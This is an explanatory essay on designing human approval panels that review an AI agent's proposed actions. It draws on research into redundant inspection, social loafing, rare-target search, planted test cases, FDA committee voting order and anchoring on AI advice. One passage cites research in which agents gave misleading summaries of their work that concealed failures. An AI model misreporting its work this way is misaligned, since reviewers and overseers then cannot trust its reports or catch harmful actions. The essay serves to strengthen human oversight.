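A second inspector can add much more when most misses come from lapses of attention. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for a letter E and ignored the letter F. A target appeared in 32 of the 320 images. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs whose members couldn't see each other's marks found 71%, slightly more than the 65% Cymek calculated for two independent solo inspectors. Given how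 well the members of those pairs did individually, *c* was only about 0.07.

Work on repeated searches helps explain why this result is so far from the screening data. In *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024), participants looked for a letter T among Ls and saw every display twice. When the letters were clear, they missed targets almost at random, and missing one the first time did little to predict missing it again. When the background was noisy and the letters varied in contrast, they missed some targets both times, and these tended to be faint. The experiments compared each person only with themselves, but a colleague will probably catch dangers missed through a random lapse more often than dangers that are hard for anyone to see.

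Li and colleagues use a slightly different model, in which a share *d* of the targets can't be found and the searcher misses the rest at random. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of harmful proposals and both miss 28%. The earlier model fits these results with a *c* of 0.5. The model of Li and colleagues fits them if 25% of the harmful proposals are impossible to spot and each reviewer misses 20% of the others. Results from pairs alone can't show which model is right, but their predictions differ once a third reviewer is added. A panel of three that must approve unanimously lets through 4.6 of the 20 harmful proposals under the earlier model and 5.1 under the model of Li and colleagues, in which no larger panel can get below 5.

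### Giving reviewers different evidence

A summary written by the agent itself is an obvious source of shared mistakes on an approval panel. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of what they had done, including reports that concealed failures. If three reviewers all rely on such a report, their approvals may provide little more assurance than one would.

Reviewers with the same training may also take the same shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to match what the agent would do and assumed that code was correct once it passed automated tests. If a proposal leaves out an important fact, such as that the destination folder is public, more reviewers won't discover it by reading the proposal carefully.

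Some of the overlap between reviewers is fairly easy to reduce. One reviewer can work from the exact command and the records it would alter, without seeing the agent's summary. Another can look up the destination in the live system. Someone from a different profession may not share the developers' shortcuts. These measures don't help if the harm depends on a fact that nobody in the organisation knows.

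Giving reviewers different evidence could help a lot. Suppose that three reviewers who read the same summary have a *c* of 0.5, so that 4.6 harmful proposals get through. If one of them works from separate evidence instead, with the same 40% miss rate but independent errors, the number falls to 2.2 (20 × 0.28 × 0.4). Two reviewers with fully separate evidence let through 3.2, which is fewer than any number of reviewers would if they all read the same summary. An organisation that has one more hour for review may therefore do better to use it to get different evidence than to add another reviewer who reads the same summary.

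Differences in temperament are less straightforward. English screening guidelines recommend pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones, and readers who recall few women with readers who recall many. Quinn and colleagues note that this is hard to organise in a busy unit. Pairs in which both readers had high recall rates agreed least. Most women they recalled didn't have cancer, and they seemed to recall different ones. Two very cautious reviewers on an approval panel could similarly block different harmless actions and still miss some of the same harmful ones.

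Members can also have different tasks. One might check where data is going, another whether the action matches the user's request, and a third whether it can be undone. This makes everyone less likely to overlook the same thing, but each question then depends on one person. Majority voting also becomes unsuitable, because two people who never checked where the data was going could outvote the one who did. Each member needs a veto over their own part, and somebody should still read the whole proposal.

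### When each checker relies on the other

In the model of correlated errors, each reviewer performs as well on a panel as alone. But with diffusion of responsibility, each person feels less responsible because others share the task, so their own catch rate falls. Psychologists call the resulting drop in effort social loafing.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) tested whether a second person protects against mistakes by an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The pilot steered with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when something needed a response. The co-pilot shared the monitoring and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

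An automated aid announced events and told the crew how to respond. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, they overlooked 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person did not significantly change either number.

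If the pairs had performed like two independent checkers, they would have followed about 1.4 fewer wrong instructions than people working alone. A study this size should have detected that difference, though it could easily have missed a smaller one. The second check may have been weak because the co-pilot had sums to do and couldn't press the buttons. The result also doesn't show whether the partners relied on each other or both relied on the aid.

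Showing some participants the word "Verify" with every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did training that told some of them they must verify each one. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 under the normal training to 2.59, but it made no difference to the events that participants overlooked.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) provides better evidence of loafing. In two experiments, participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only the team to be evaluated each made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, they did no better than one person. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as well as people working alone, and together they found more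 failures than one person did.

Loafing and correlated errors can together make two reviewers catch fewer harmful proposals than one. Suppose the reviewers in the running example each catch 25% fewer harmful proposals when they work in pairs, or 45% instead of 60%. If their errors are independent and each has a veto, a pair lets through 6.1 of the 20 harmful proposals, compared with 8 for one diligent reviewer. If their errors are correlated, with *c* at 0.5, the pair lets through 8.5.

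People don't always loaf when they share a task. In Cymek's experiment, members of a pair searched for as long as people working alone, even though they expected only the team to be evaluated. They had no other task, and neither could see what the partner had marked. In a second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but found about as many of the targets the partner had left unmarked as people working alone did. In an earlier study by Cymek, people had several tasks at once, and second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results checked substantially less.

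According to The Psychologist, participants who worked with a robot looked for defects less attentively than those who worked alone, even though they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. A panel could also review proposals less attentively if it knows an automated check has already screened them.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it, but the evidence that this prevents errors is thin. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one checker and 2.12 with two, a 29% reduction. The researchers who ran the comparison questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically.

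One hospital in Victoria, Australia, let a single nurse check medications that had previously needed two nurses. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports four administration errors in the seven months of the study and five in the same months of the previous year. With so few errors, the comparison was unlikely to show a difference even if there was one.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the comparisons in that review did not define independent double-checking or establish how closely nurses followed it. Requiring a second check therefore has no proven benefit, but these comparisons can't show whether a check that is actually done independently would reduce errors.

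Nurses use the term "double-check" for anything from a separate verification to a quick confirmation of what a colleague has just said. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists several reasons why nurses skip or shorten these checks, including interruptions, high workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a completed record doesn't prove that the check was independent or attentive. The same could be true of the verifications logged automatically under the EU's AI Act.

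### Rare harms and long queues

Even a diligent reviewer becomes less likely to report something that rarely appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first experiment on this effect, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for trained radiologists and airport security staff.

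*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that there was no target, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average shift, but the direction was consistent.

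This shift can be reasonable, because when most suspicions are false alarms, someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should need more evidence before refusing. But the threshold formula already takes rarity into account, so if reviewers also adjust for it in their own judgments, the panel counts it twice.

Suppose the shift lowers each reviewer's refusal rate from 60% to 45% for harmful proposals and from 10% to 5% for harmless ones. Reviewers are then roughly as good at telling the two apart, but they need more evidence before they refuse. An independent, unanimous panel of three now lets through 3.3 harmful proposals instead of 1.3 and refuses 140 harmless ones instead of 266. If a wrongful approval is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the total loss falls slightly, from 330 to 306. If it is 200 times as bad, the loss rises from 522 to 805. The panel should therefore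 know which standard to apply, and a clear standard matters more as the stakes rise.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. The researchers tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. If mind wandering causes most misses, a second reviewer should help, because two people's minds rarely wander at the same moment. Adding reviewers is less likely to fix a shift in what they consider suspicious, because everyone working on the same queue is likely to shift in the same way.

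A second searcher may help little when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked, inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, and that it also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, write that when one searcher in Wolfe's pairs missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Cymek's pairs did much better, but they were looking for targets in 10% of images, and how much a second person helps may depend on the task as well as on rarity.

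Requiring more reviewers per proposal also gives each reviewer more to read. If six reviewers share 1,000 proposals, each person reads about 167 when a proposal needs one reviewer and 500 when it needs three, which may leave only a third of the time for each proposal. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Cymek's inspectors sped up from 8.8 seconds per image in the first quarter of the session to 6.9 in the last, although the number of targets they found didn't fall significantly.

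Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who mainly approve an AI's work may gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and giving them ways to maintain their expertise. Rotating a panel's members has a drawback, though, because they need to know the systems well enough to recognise an unusual action.

### Measuring the panel with planted cases

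A panel's joint miss rate is the share of harmful proposals that all its members approve. The panel can't learn this rate from its ordinary records, because nobody knows about a harmful action that everyone approved until it does visible damage. The panel can measure it with planted cases, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's study. Airports already use software that inserts false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine.

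Suppose an organisation puts 100 planted cases before two reviewers, who judge them separately. Both approve 28 cases, exactly one approves 24, and both refuse 48. Each reviewer has therefore approved 40% on average. Independent reviewers with that miss rate would disagree on 48% of cases (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). These two disagree on only 24%, so

*c* = 1 − 24 ÷ 48 = 0.5

The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.09 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.67. Across that interval, a unanimous panel of three with the same miss rate would wrongly approve between 3.5 and 5.8 of the 20 harmful proposals. With 25 planted cases, the interval for *c* would run from about 0.15 to 0.85, and narrowing it to 0.1 on either side would take around 310 cases.

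For many decisions, knowing the joint miss rate is enough. If a panel of three unanimously approves 23 of 100 planted cases, its true joint miss rate is probably between 16% and 32%. That range excludes the 6.4% expected if the reviewers' errors were independent. Even a panel that stops all 30 planted cases in a small test could still miss nearly 10% of similar cases.

The mix of planted cases also affects *c*. Suppose half are obvious, so that each reviewer misses 10% of them, and half are subtle, so that each misses 70%. Two reviewers who judge every case independently will still both miss 25% of the total, because their misses fall mostly on the subtle half. The formula then gives a *c* of about 0.38. That figure is misleading if real harmful proposals don't vary in the same way, so an organisation should report results for each type of case. Planted cases also can't cover dangers that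 nobody in the organisation has thought of.

Every member has to judge every planted case, and the system has to record each vote. If a proposal stops at the first refusal, later reviewers see only the cases that earlier ones missed. Their catch rate on those cases is useful, but it doesn't directly measure how they would do on the full set.

Planting harmful cases among real proposals takes reviewers' time and can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Adding 100 planted cases to 1,000 real proposals raises the harmful share from 2% to about 11%, and reviewers who expect more harmful cases are likely to refuse more proposals, harmful or not. Ten planted cases per 1,000 would raise the share only to 3%, but the organisation would then need 10,000 real proposals to collect 100 results.

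Chen and Howe tested whether that change in behaviour could be useful. In one condition, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person made the initial search of each image, and the searchers spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants, who knew about the planting, found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without didn't clearly improve. In the first of the two experiments, they averaged 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds when two people searched every image. Each experiment included only seven pairs of initial searchers, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

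In the experiments on shared monitoring, partners kept working because they expected individual feedback. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it repeatedly confirmed that nothing was there. A panel could avoid much of this problem by giving each member periodic results on the planted cases and no feedback on routine approvals.

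## Voting at the same time or in turn

A second or third reviewer adds little if reviewers make the same mistakes, which can easily happen when they copy each other's votes. Simultaneous voting prevents copying because every member commits a vote before seeing anyone else's. Members can still vote at different times if software hides each vote until all are in. In sequential voting, members vote in turn and later members see the earlier votes. A panel can end up voting sequentially unintentionally, for instance if its approval tool displays each decision as it comes in.

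### How a cascade starts

Economists call it herding when people vote with earlier voters against their own assessment. Two papers from 1992, one by Abhijit Banerjee and one by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that people can herd even if they reason correctly. In the papers' models, people act one after another. Each person has some private evidence and sees what earlier people did, but not their evidence.

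Suppose that half of the proposals reaching a panel are harmful. Each reviewer either notices a warning sign or doesn't, and this evidence points the right way 70% of the time. Reviewers vote for whichever answer looks more probable, and follow their own evidence if both look equally likely. A cascade can then start like this:

1. The first reviewer has only their own evidence and votes accordingly, so the vote reveals what they found.
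2. The second reviewer sees that vote. If their own evidence points the other way, the two cancel out and they follow their own. The second vote therefore also reveals what the reviewer found.
3. If both have approved, a third reviewer who notices a warning sign has two pieces of evidence that the proposal is harmless and one that it is harmful. The odds are 7 to 3 that it is harmless, so the third reviewer approves despite the warning sign.
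4. The fourth reviewer knows that the third would have approved either way and learns nothing from the third vote. They face the same odds as the third reviewer and approve too, as does everyone after them.

This is an informational cascade. Later reviewers may notice one warning sign after another, but the signs don't affect their votes. If the first two reviewers disagree, their votes cancel out and the third starts the process again.

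The table compares this with simultaneous voting in which everyone follows their own evidence. It gives wrongful approvals as a share of harmful proposals.

| Panel and rule | Wrongful approval, same time | Wrongful approval, in turn | Unanimous votes, same time | Unanimous votes, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, two must approve | 21.6% | 21.6% | 37% | 58% |
| Three members, all must approve | 2.7% | 9.0% | 37% | 58% |
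| Five members, three must approve | 16.3% | 18.1% | 17% | 58% |
| Eleven members, six must approve | 7.8% | 15.7% | 2% | 58% |

With three members and majority rule, herding turns some 2–1 votes into 3–0 votes but never changes the outcome, because the first two members' matching votes have already decided it by the time the third follows them. In larger panels, herding also causes more errors. Adding members to a panel that votes in turn hardly reduces its error rate, which never falls below about 15.5%.

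Herding also makes a unanimous vote less informative. In this example, a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time if members vote simultaneously but 84.5% of the time if they vote in turn, and an organisation that reads only the tally can't tell which method was used.

When three reviewers vote in turn and all must approve, the panel loses its third veto and performs like a panel of two. Wrongful refusals also fall, from 65.7% to 51%, so losing the veto does net harm only if a wrongful approval is more than 7/3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A third reviewer who weighed the costs that way would refuse even at odds of 7 to 3 that the action was safe. The danger comes from reviewers who choose the more likely answer when the stakes call for a stricter test.

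The same is true in the running example, where two approvals from colleagues outweigh a warning sign if a wrongful approval is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal (see the section on thresholds). At 50 times it takes three approvals, and at 200 times four. A panel of three that faces very serious harm therefore has no good reason to herd, because its third member sees at most two approvals. If the third member follows the other two anyway, 3.2 of the 20 harmful proposals get through instead of 1.3. At a ratio of 200, this raises the panel's total loss from 522 to 826.

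### The FDA changes how its committees vote

The best field evidence on voting order comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which consults committees of outside experts about drugs and medical devices that are hard to evaluate. Until 2007, committee members voted aloud in turn, sometimes giving reasons. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes the first member to vote at a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, who told the chairman, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

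Herding is normally invisible, because nobody else knows how a member would have voted alone. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes a case where a member came close to admitting it. In 2003, a committee had to decide whether it could rule out a side effect of Ariflo, a lung drug, as a safety concern. One member thought everyone should answer no, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far", provided there was follow-up. The committee recorded twelve yes votes.

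The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommended the simultaneous voting that committees had adopted in the summer of 2007. It warned of "momentum" when early votes point the same way, and of comments during the vote that could change what later members thought they were voting on. Under the new procedure, members discuss the question and settle its meaning, then vote at the same time. Committees did this at first by raising hands and later with electronic buttons. Afterwards, the committee reads each member's name and vote into the record, and members can explain their votes. The FDA ruled out secret ballots because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion.

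Settling the question before the vote solved a separate problem, which is that conditional approvals can be counted as full approvals. In 2005, a committee officially voted 17 to 15 in favour of allowing Vioxx back on the market. Urfalino and Costa note that four of the 17 had approved only with conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Without those four, the count was 13 for and 15 against. Conditional answers changed the result in only this one of the 38 votes they studied, but an approval panel could easily have the same problem. A reviewer who says "yes, if it runs on the test database first" has approved a different action. The panel should treat that vote as a refusal or hold a new vote on the revised command.

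### What happened to votes and discussions

In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou compared votes on 1,091 questions at 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016, before and after the change. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the change and 26% after it. After adjusting for the product, the question and the members, they estimate that the unanimous share fell from 44.5% to 32.1%.

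The discussions before the votes changed too. Chan and Markou used software that places words with similar meanings close together in a 100-dimensional space, and found that the words within meetings were more widely spread after 2007. Members also spoke for more equal lengths of time, and the share of questions that named a particular colleague rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

Chan and Markou attribute this to incentives. If members vote in turn and explain their votes, someone can stay quiet in the discussion and still learn what most colleagues think before voting. If everyone votes at once, members can learn this only from the discussion. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The increase in spread averaged about 3% per dimension, and spread fell slightly in the five dimensions with the most variation. Members may also have used a wider range of words without bringing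 up more facts relevant to the decision.

The effect on discussion may not occur in an approval panel. FDA committees usually met for a whole day, and members knew the voting procedure in advance. If three reviewers read a proposal separately and never discuss it, hiding their votes from each other would only prevent herding.

### Whether the recommendations got better

Chan and Markou also checked what happened to 215 drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved. Of the 70 from before the change, 6 (8.6%) later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of the 145 (3.4%) from after it. Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

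With only 11 withdrawals, this difference could be due to chance. Drugs approved earlier also had more years for problems to be discovered. Chan and Markou allowed for this by estimating the rate at which drugs still on the market were withdrawn. The estimated rate was lower after the change, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, an article from Goizueta Business School at Chan's own university, gives the two percentages as evidence of better decisions without mentioning the lack of statistical significance.

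The drop in new boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety warning on a drug's label, was statistically significant. Before the change, 14 of 43 drugs (33%) approved without a boxed warning later received one, compared with 6 of 68 (9%) after it. The rate at which the FDA strengthened existing boxed warnings did not change significantly.

Even the significant result has another possible explanation. The FDA put boxed warnings on 39% of the drugs at approval before the change (27 of 70) and on 53% after it (77 of 145). If the agency started warning about known risks earlier, fewer drugs would need a new warning later. Better committee discussions could have led to these earlier warnings, but so could greater caution among FDA staff, since the agency had faced heavy criticism after Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

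The main difficulty with any before-and-after comparison is that something else may have changed at the same time. All the committees switched together, so Chan and Markou had no comparison group that kept the old procedure. Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007) describes the new voting method as part of a wider set of reforms that included draft limits on members' financial conflicts of interest. Chan and Markou adjusted for those conflicts and for committee make-up. Their findings held when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change, compared meetings with the same chair, or studied committees where most members had served under both procedures.

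These checks make a change in membership an unlikely explanation for the fall in unanimous votes, but they don't rule out that the same people had become more cautious. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that simultaneous voting reduces unanimity, but much weaker that it makes recommendations safer. There is no direct evidence on wrongful refusals, because no one can observe how safe a rejected drug would have been on the market.

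### How much herding there was

Unanimous votes could have fallen because members stopped herding, because better discussions brought out real disagreements, or both. Chan and Markou estimate that more diverse discussion accounts for about half of the fall. Their estimate for the rest is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is so imprecise that herding could still explain most of the fall. *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, which uses a separate statistical model of FDA committees, finds that deliberation significantly improves their accuracy. This makes it more plausible that discussion contributed to the fall.

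Newham and Midjord tried to measure herding directly, using 10,466 votes on 813 questions. The vote was unanimous 48% of the time when members voted in turn and 29% of the time when they voted at the same time. In their statistical model, some members vote only on their own evidence and others also take account of earlier votes. They use the simultaneous votes to help estimate how much members agree when they can't see each other's choices, and the exact order of the sequential votes to help work out who follows whom.

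They estimate that about half of the members were willing to herd, but that only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, in which a member voted differently than they would have on their own evidence. The share of herd votes can be this low because a member who is willing to herd often agrees with the earlier voters anyway, or has evidence that outweighs the earlier votes.

In the example where all three reviewers must approve, the rate of wrongful approval was 2.7% without herding and 9% when the third reviewer always herded. If half of third reviewers were willing to herd, the rate would be 5.9%. Where each reviewer has a veto, even a fairly low share of herd votes can therefore raise wrongful approvals substantially, because those votes replace refusals that would have blocked the action.

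Temporary committee members were more willing to herd than regular ones, by 55% to 38%. When a panel brings in an outside specialist for an unusual action, it therefore has particular reason to hide the other votes from that person, who may know the most about the danger but be the least used to objecting in that group.

The estimates depend on the model's assumption that members otherwise behaved the same way under both procedures. If simultaneous voting also changed the discussions, as Chan and Markou argue, those changes may explain some of what Newham and Midjord count as herding. Newham and Midjord's conclusion that simultaneous voting makes committees more accurate comes from the same model rather than from an independent check against what happened to the drugs.

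### Speaking order matters too

People who vote at the same time have still heard what others said beforehand. Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, studied an FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. They included meetings where the panel voted on approving a device and at least one member disagreed with the majority. Members whose seats gave them a later turn to speak were significantly more likely to be in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously.

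Simple herding would produce the opposite pattern, with later members joining the majority. *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making*, which also covers FDA device panels, suggests that later speakers are less able to get their concerns discussed. Someone who raises a danger near the end may keep their doubts but fail to persuade colleagues who have been discussing something else.

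The evidence for simultaneous votes is weaker than for sequential ones (*p* = 0.045 compared with 0.0058), and all of it comes from one panel. If at least one device panel sometimes voted simultaneously before 2007, the periods before and after that year were less different than Chan and Markou assume, and their comparison of the two periods would tend to understate the effect.

An approval panel can reduce the problem with little effort by having every reviewer write down their concerns before anyone speaks, then discussing all of them. It can also change who speaks first from one proposal to the next. Otherwise, the panel could use up its time on another question before it hears from the reviewer who knows the affected system best.

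### Why order might not matter

The case against sequential voting is weaker if members consider when their votes would decide the result. In *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, Dekel and Piccione (2000) studied voters who have equally good evidence and choose between two options. They proved that if a shared strategy that uses this evidence is an equilibrium in simultaneous voting, meaning no voter would do better by switching alone, it is also an equilibrium in any voting order.

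Suppose a proposal needs approval from two of three reviewers. A reviewer's vote changes the result only if the other two disagree with each other, so in a simultaneous vote a strategic reviewer already assumes that they do. If the panel votes in turn and the first two reviewers disagree, the third sees what they would have assumed anyway. If the first two agree, the third vote can't change the result. Seeing the earlier votes therefore gives the third reviewer no reason to change strategy.

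In the models of Banerjee and of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, each person chooses for themselves, so anyone who copies a mistake is harmed by it. A panel makes one decision for everyone, and later members can correct an early mistake while the outcome is still open. Dekel and Piccione therefore warn against assuming that a decision is worse because members appear to have copied earlier votes.

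Under unanimity, they prove that essentially all the equilibria are the same in any order, even if members have different evidence or preferences. As the section on thresholds explained, a strategic member of a panel that must be unanimous votes as if everyone else had approved, and the last member of a panel that votes in turn can see that everyone else has.

This weakens the earlier comparison between 2.7% and 9%, because the 2.7% figure depends on simultaneous voters following their own evidence. If they reasoned strategically and considered both errors equally bad, a reviewer who noticed a warning sign would still approve about 31% of the time. The panel would then approve 14.1% of harmful proposals, even though nobody could see the other votes.

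In practice, hiding the votes probably helps. In the jury experiments, people reasoned strategically less than the theory predicts, and imagining that two colleagues have approved takes more effort than seeing their approvals on a screen. Dekel and Piccione also show only that voting in turn can work as well as voting simultaneously. Herding can be an equilibrium too. They cite work by Fey and by Wit on an equilibrium in which members follow their own evidence until one side leads by two votes, and then everyone joins that side.

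Their theorem also leaves out discussion before the vote and assumes that members care only about the result. But a reviewer who worries about being the only objector has a personal reason to follow earlier votes. Under any voting rule except unanimity, the theorem requires members to have equally good evidence, because a later member who knows which colleague is the expert learns something from that colleague's vote.

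Voting in turn can even produce better decisions than voting at the same time. Dekel and Piccione give an example with three voters, where some evidence rules an option out and other evidence is only mildly unfavourable. The first voter rejects the option only on finding decisive evidence against it, and the other two then reject it too. When all three vote at the same time, the other two can't learn of this evidence and may outvote the person who has it. An approval panel can get the same benefit more easily by asking members to report any definite flaw before the vote or by letting them veto on that ground.

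### Calling another reviewer only when needed

Reviewing in turn can also save time. For example, the two-of-three panel described earlier calls its third member only if the first two disagree. This largely avoids herding if the first two reviewers can't see each other's votes. The third has no majority to follow, because the first two votes are split. As long as two of three is the right threshold for the stakes, a third reviewer who knows about the split still does best to follow their own evidence. Being called in as a tiebreaker may affect people in other ways, which the next sections discuss for disagreements between a human and an AI.

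To keep the third reviewer from knowing when they are breaking a tie, the organisation can hide the earlier votes and also send that reviewer some proposals on which the first two agreed. In the running example, the first two disagree on about 186 of the 1,000 proposals. If the third reviewer also read another 186 on which the first two agreed, only half of the third reviewer's cases would be disputes. The total would rise from about 2,190 readings to about 2,370, still well below the full panel's 3,000.

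Calling reviewers one at a time works less well when approval must be unanimous. If the process stops at the first refusal, a third reviewer who is asked to vote knows that the first two approved. Hiding the votes doesn't help unless reviewers also don't know their place in the order. Stopping at the first refusal also saves little reading when most proposals are harmless, so for serious actions it isn't worth weakening the last reviewer's veto.

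### Letting junior members vote first

If a panel has to vote in turn, for example on a call during an emergency, its members can vote in order from most junior to most senior, so that nobody has to contradict a more senior colleague who has already voted. How well this works depends on how much better the senior member's judgment is.

Suppose again that half of all proposals are harmful. Two junior reviewers are right 70% of the time and a senior one is right 80% of the time, and everybody knows this. Each reviewer votes for the answer that looks more likely, taking into account any votes they have seen. Suppose also that when they vote at the same time, everyone follows their own evidence.

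| Voting procedure | Correct decisions, two of three must approve | Wrongful approval, all must approve | Wrongful refusal, all must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same time | 82.6% | 1.8% | 60.8% |
| Juniors first | 82.6% | 9.0% | 51.0% |
| Senior first | 80.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

When the senior member votes first, both juniors follow, so the panel repeats one person's judgment. Having the juniors vote first restores the full benefit of majority voting. But if all three must approve, the senior reviewer may defer to two junior approvals, and the panel lets through five times as many harmful proposals as it would with simultaneous voting.

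If the senior reviewer were right 90% of the time, their evidence would outweigh both juniors' combined. Majority decisions would be right 90% of the time if the senior reviewer voted first, compared with 86.8% under the other two procedures. This fits Dekel and Piccione's reported result that it is best for better-informed members to vote earlier when all members share the same goal and each receives one of two possible signals. But the juniors' votes add nothing in this example, so the panel would do just as well to let the senior reviewer decide alone.

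Dekel and Piccione contrast their result with that of Ottaviani and Sørensen, who found that the opposite order is best when experts care about looking well informed. That situation is probably closer to a workplace, where a junior engineer may not want to disagree with the person who writes their performance review. Voting first spares the junior engineer from openly contradicting the reviewer, but the reviewer will still see the vote. Dekel and Piccione doubt that there is a general rule for the best order, because they can also construct cases where the best-informed member should not go first.

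Having junior members vote first may also have a drawback if members explain their votes as they cast them. The senior reviewer then speaks last, and on the heart-device panel, members who spoke last ended up in the minority most often. A senior reviewer who has found a definite flaw should report it before the voting starts.

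## How an AI recommendation influences a group

Hiding votes stops reviewers from copying each other, but they can still all copy the same AI. A recommendation that every member reads before voting works like an early vote that the whole panel has seen. The amount of harm depends on why reviewers move towards the recommendation.

### Anchoring, automation bias and good reasons to agree

Sometimes people agree with an AI because it is usually right, which is justified updating. Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 79% of the time, so the reviewer should always accept the AI's answer. The reviewer will then follow every wrong recommendation, which is 100% over-reliance, but will be right 90% of the time instead of 70%. A high rate of over-reliance therefore doesn't prove bias.

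Anchoring means giving the first value or recommendation one sees more weight than the evidence for it warrants. Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of checking for oneself, as students often did in Skitka's flight simulator.

Final decisions alone can't separate these explanations. Researchers also need each person's judgment before the advice and the adviser's error rate. Some further tests help:

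- If people move towards a number they know to be random, that is anchoring, because the number gives them no reason to move.
- If the same advice has more effect when people see it before the evidence than after it, that also suggests anchoring, since the order doesn't change what the advice is worth.
- If people open fewer records or spend less time on them when advice is available, and then miss errors those records would have revealed, that suggests automation bias.

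For numerical estimates, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their overall performance, and its estimates influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own first estimates did. If the influence were equal, the advice would have a weight of 0.5, as when someone who first says 40% and hears 60% settles on 50%. Experts abandoned a correct first estimate for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%.

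Rosbach and colleagues interpret the AI's influence as anchoring, but they also note that giving advice a weight of about one half is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, which could also be either anchoring or a rational response, because people who have less time to look have less reason to trust their own estimate.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) comes closer to separating the explanations because it records beliefs as probabilities. In the experiment, 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, saw an AI's answer and could then revise their judgment. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it, so most would have been right more often if they had always followed the AI.

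When the AI contradicted them, participants who were unsure revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule would justify, and those who were almost certain revised them more. People who leaned slightly towards "under 21" and were told "over 21" raised their estimated chance of "over 21" by about 8 percentage points, when Bayes' rule and the AI's error rates would justify about 24. People who were almost certain of "under 21" raised their estimate from 2.5% to 32% on average, when Bayes' rule would justify a rise to only about 7%. This calculation assumes that the AI's errors were independent of theirs and takes their first estimates at face value, so some of the large shift may be a sensible correction for overconfidence. Telling half the participants how accurate the AI was hardly changed how they revised their beliefs.

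The large shift is more worrying for an approval panel, because the panel most needs refusals from reviewers who are almost certain that a command is dangerous.

### Individuals and wrong answers

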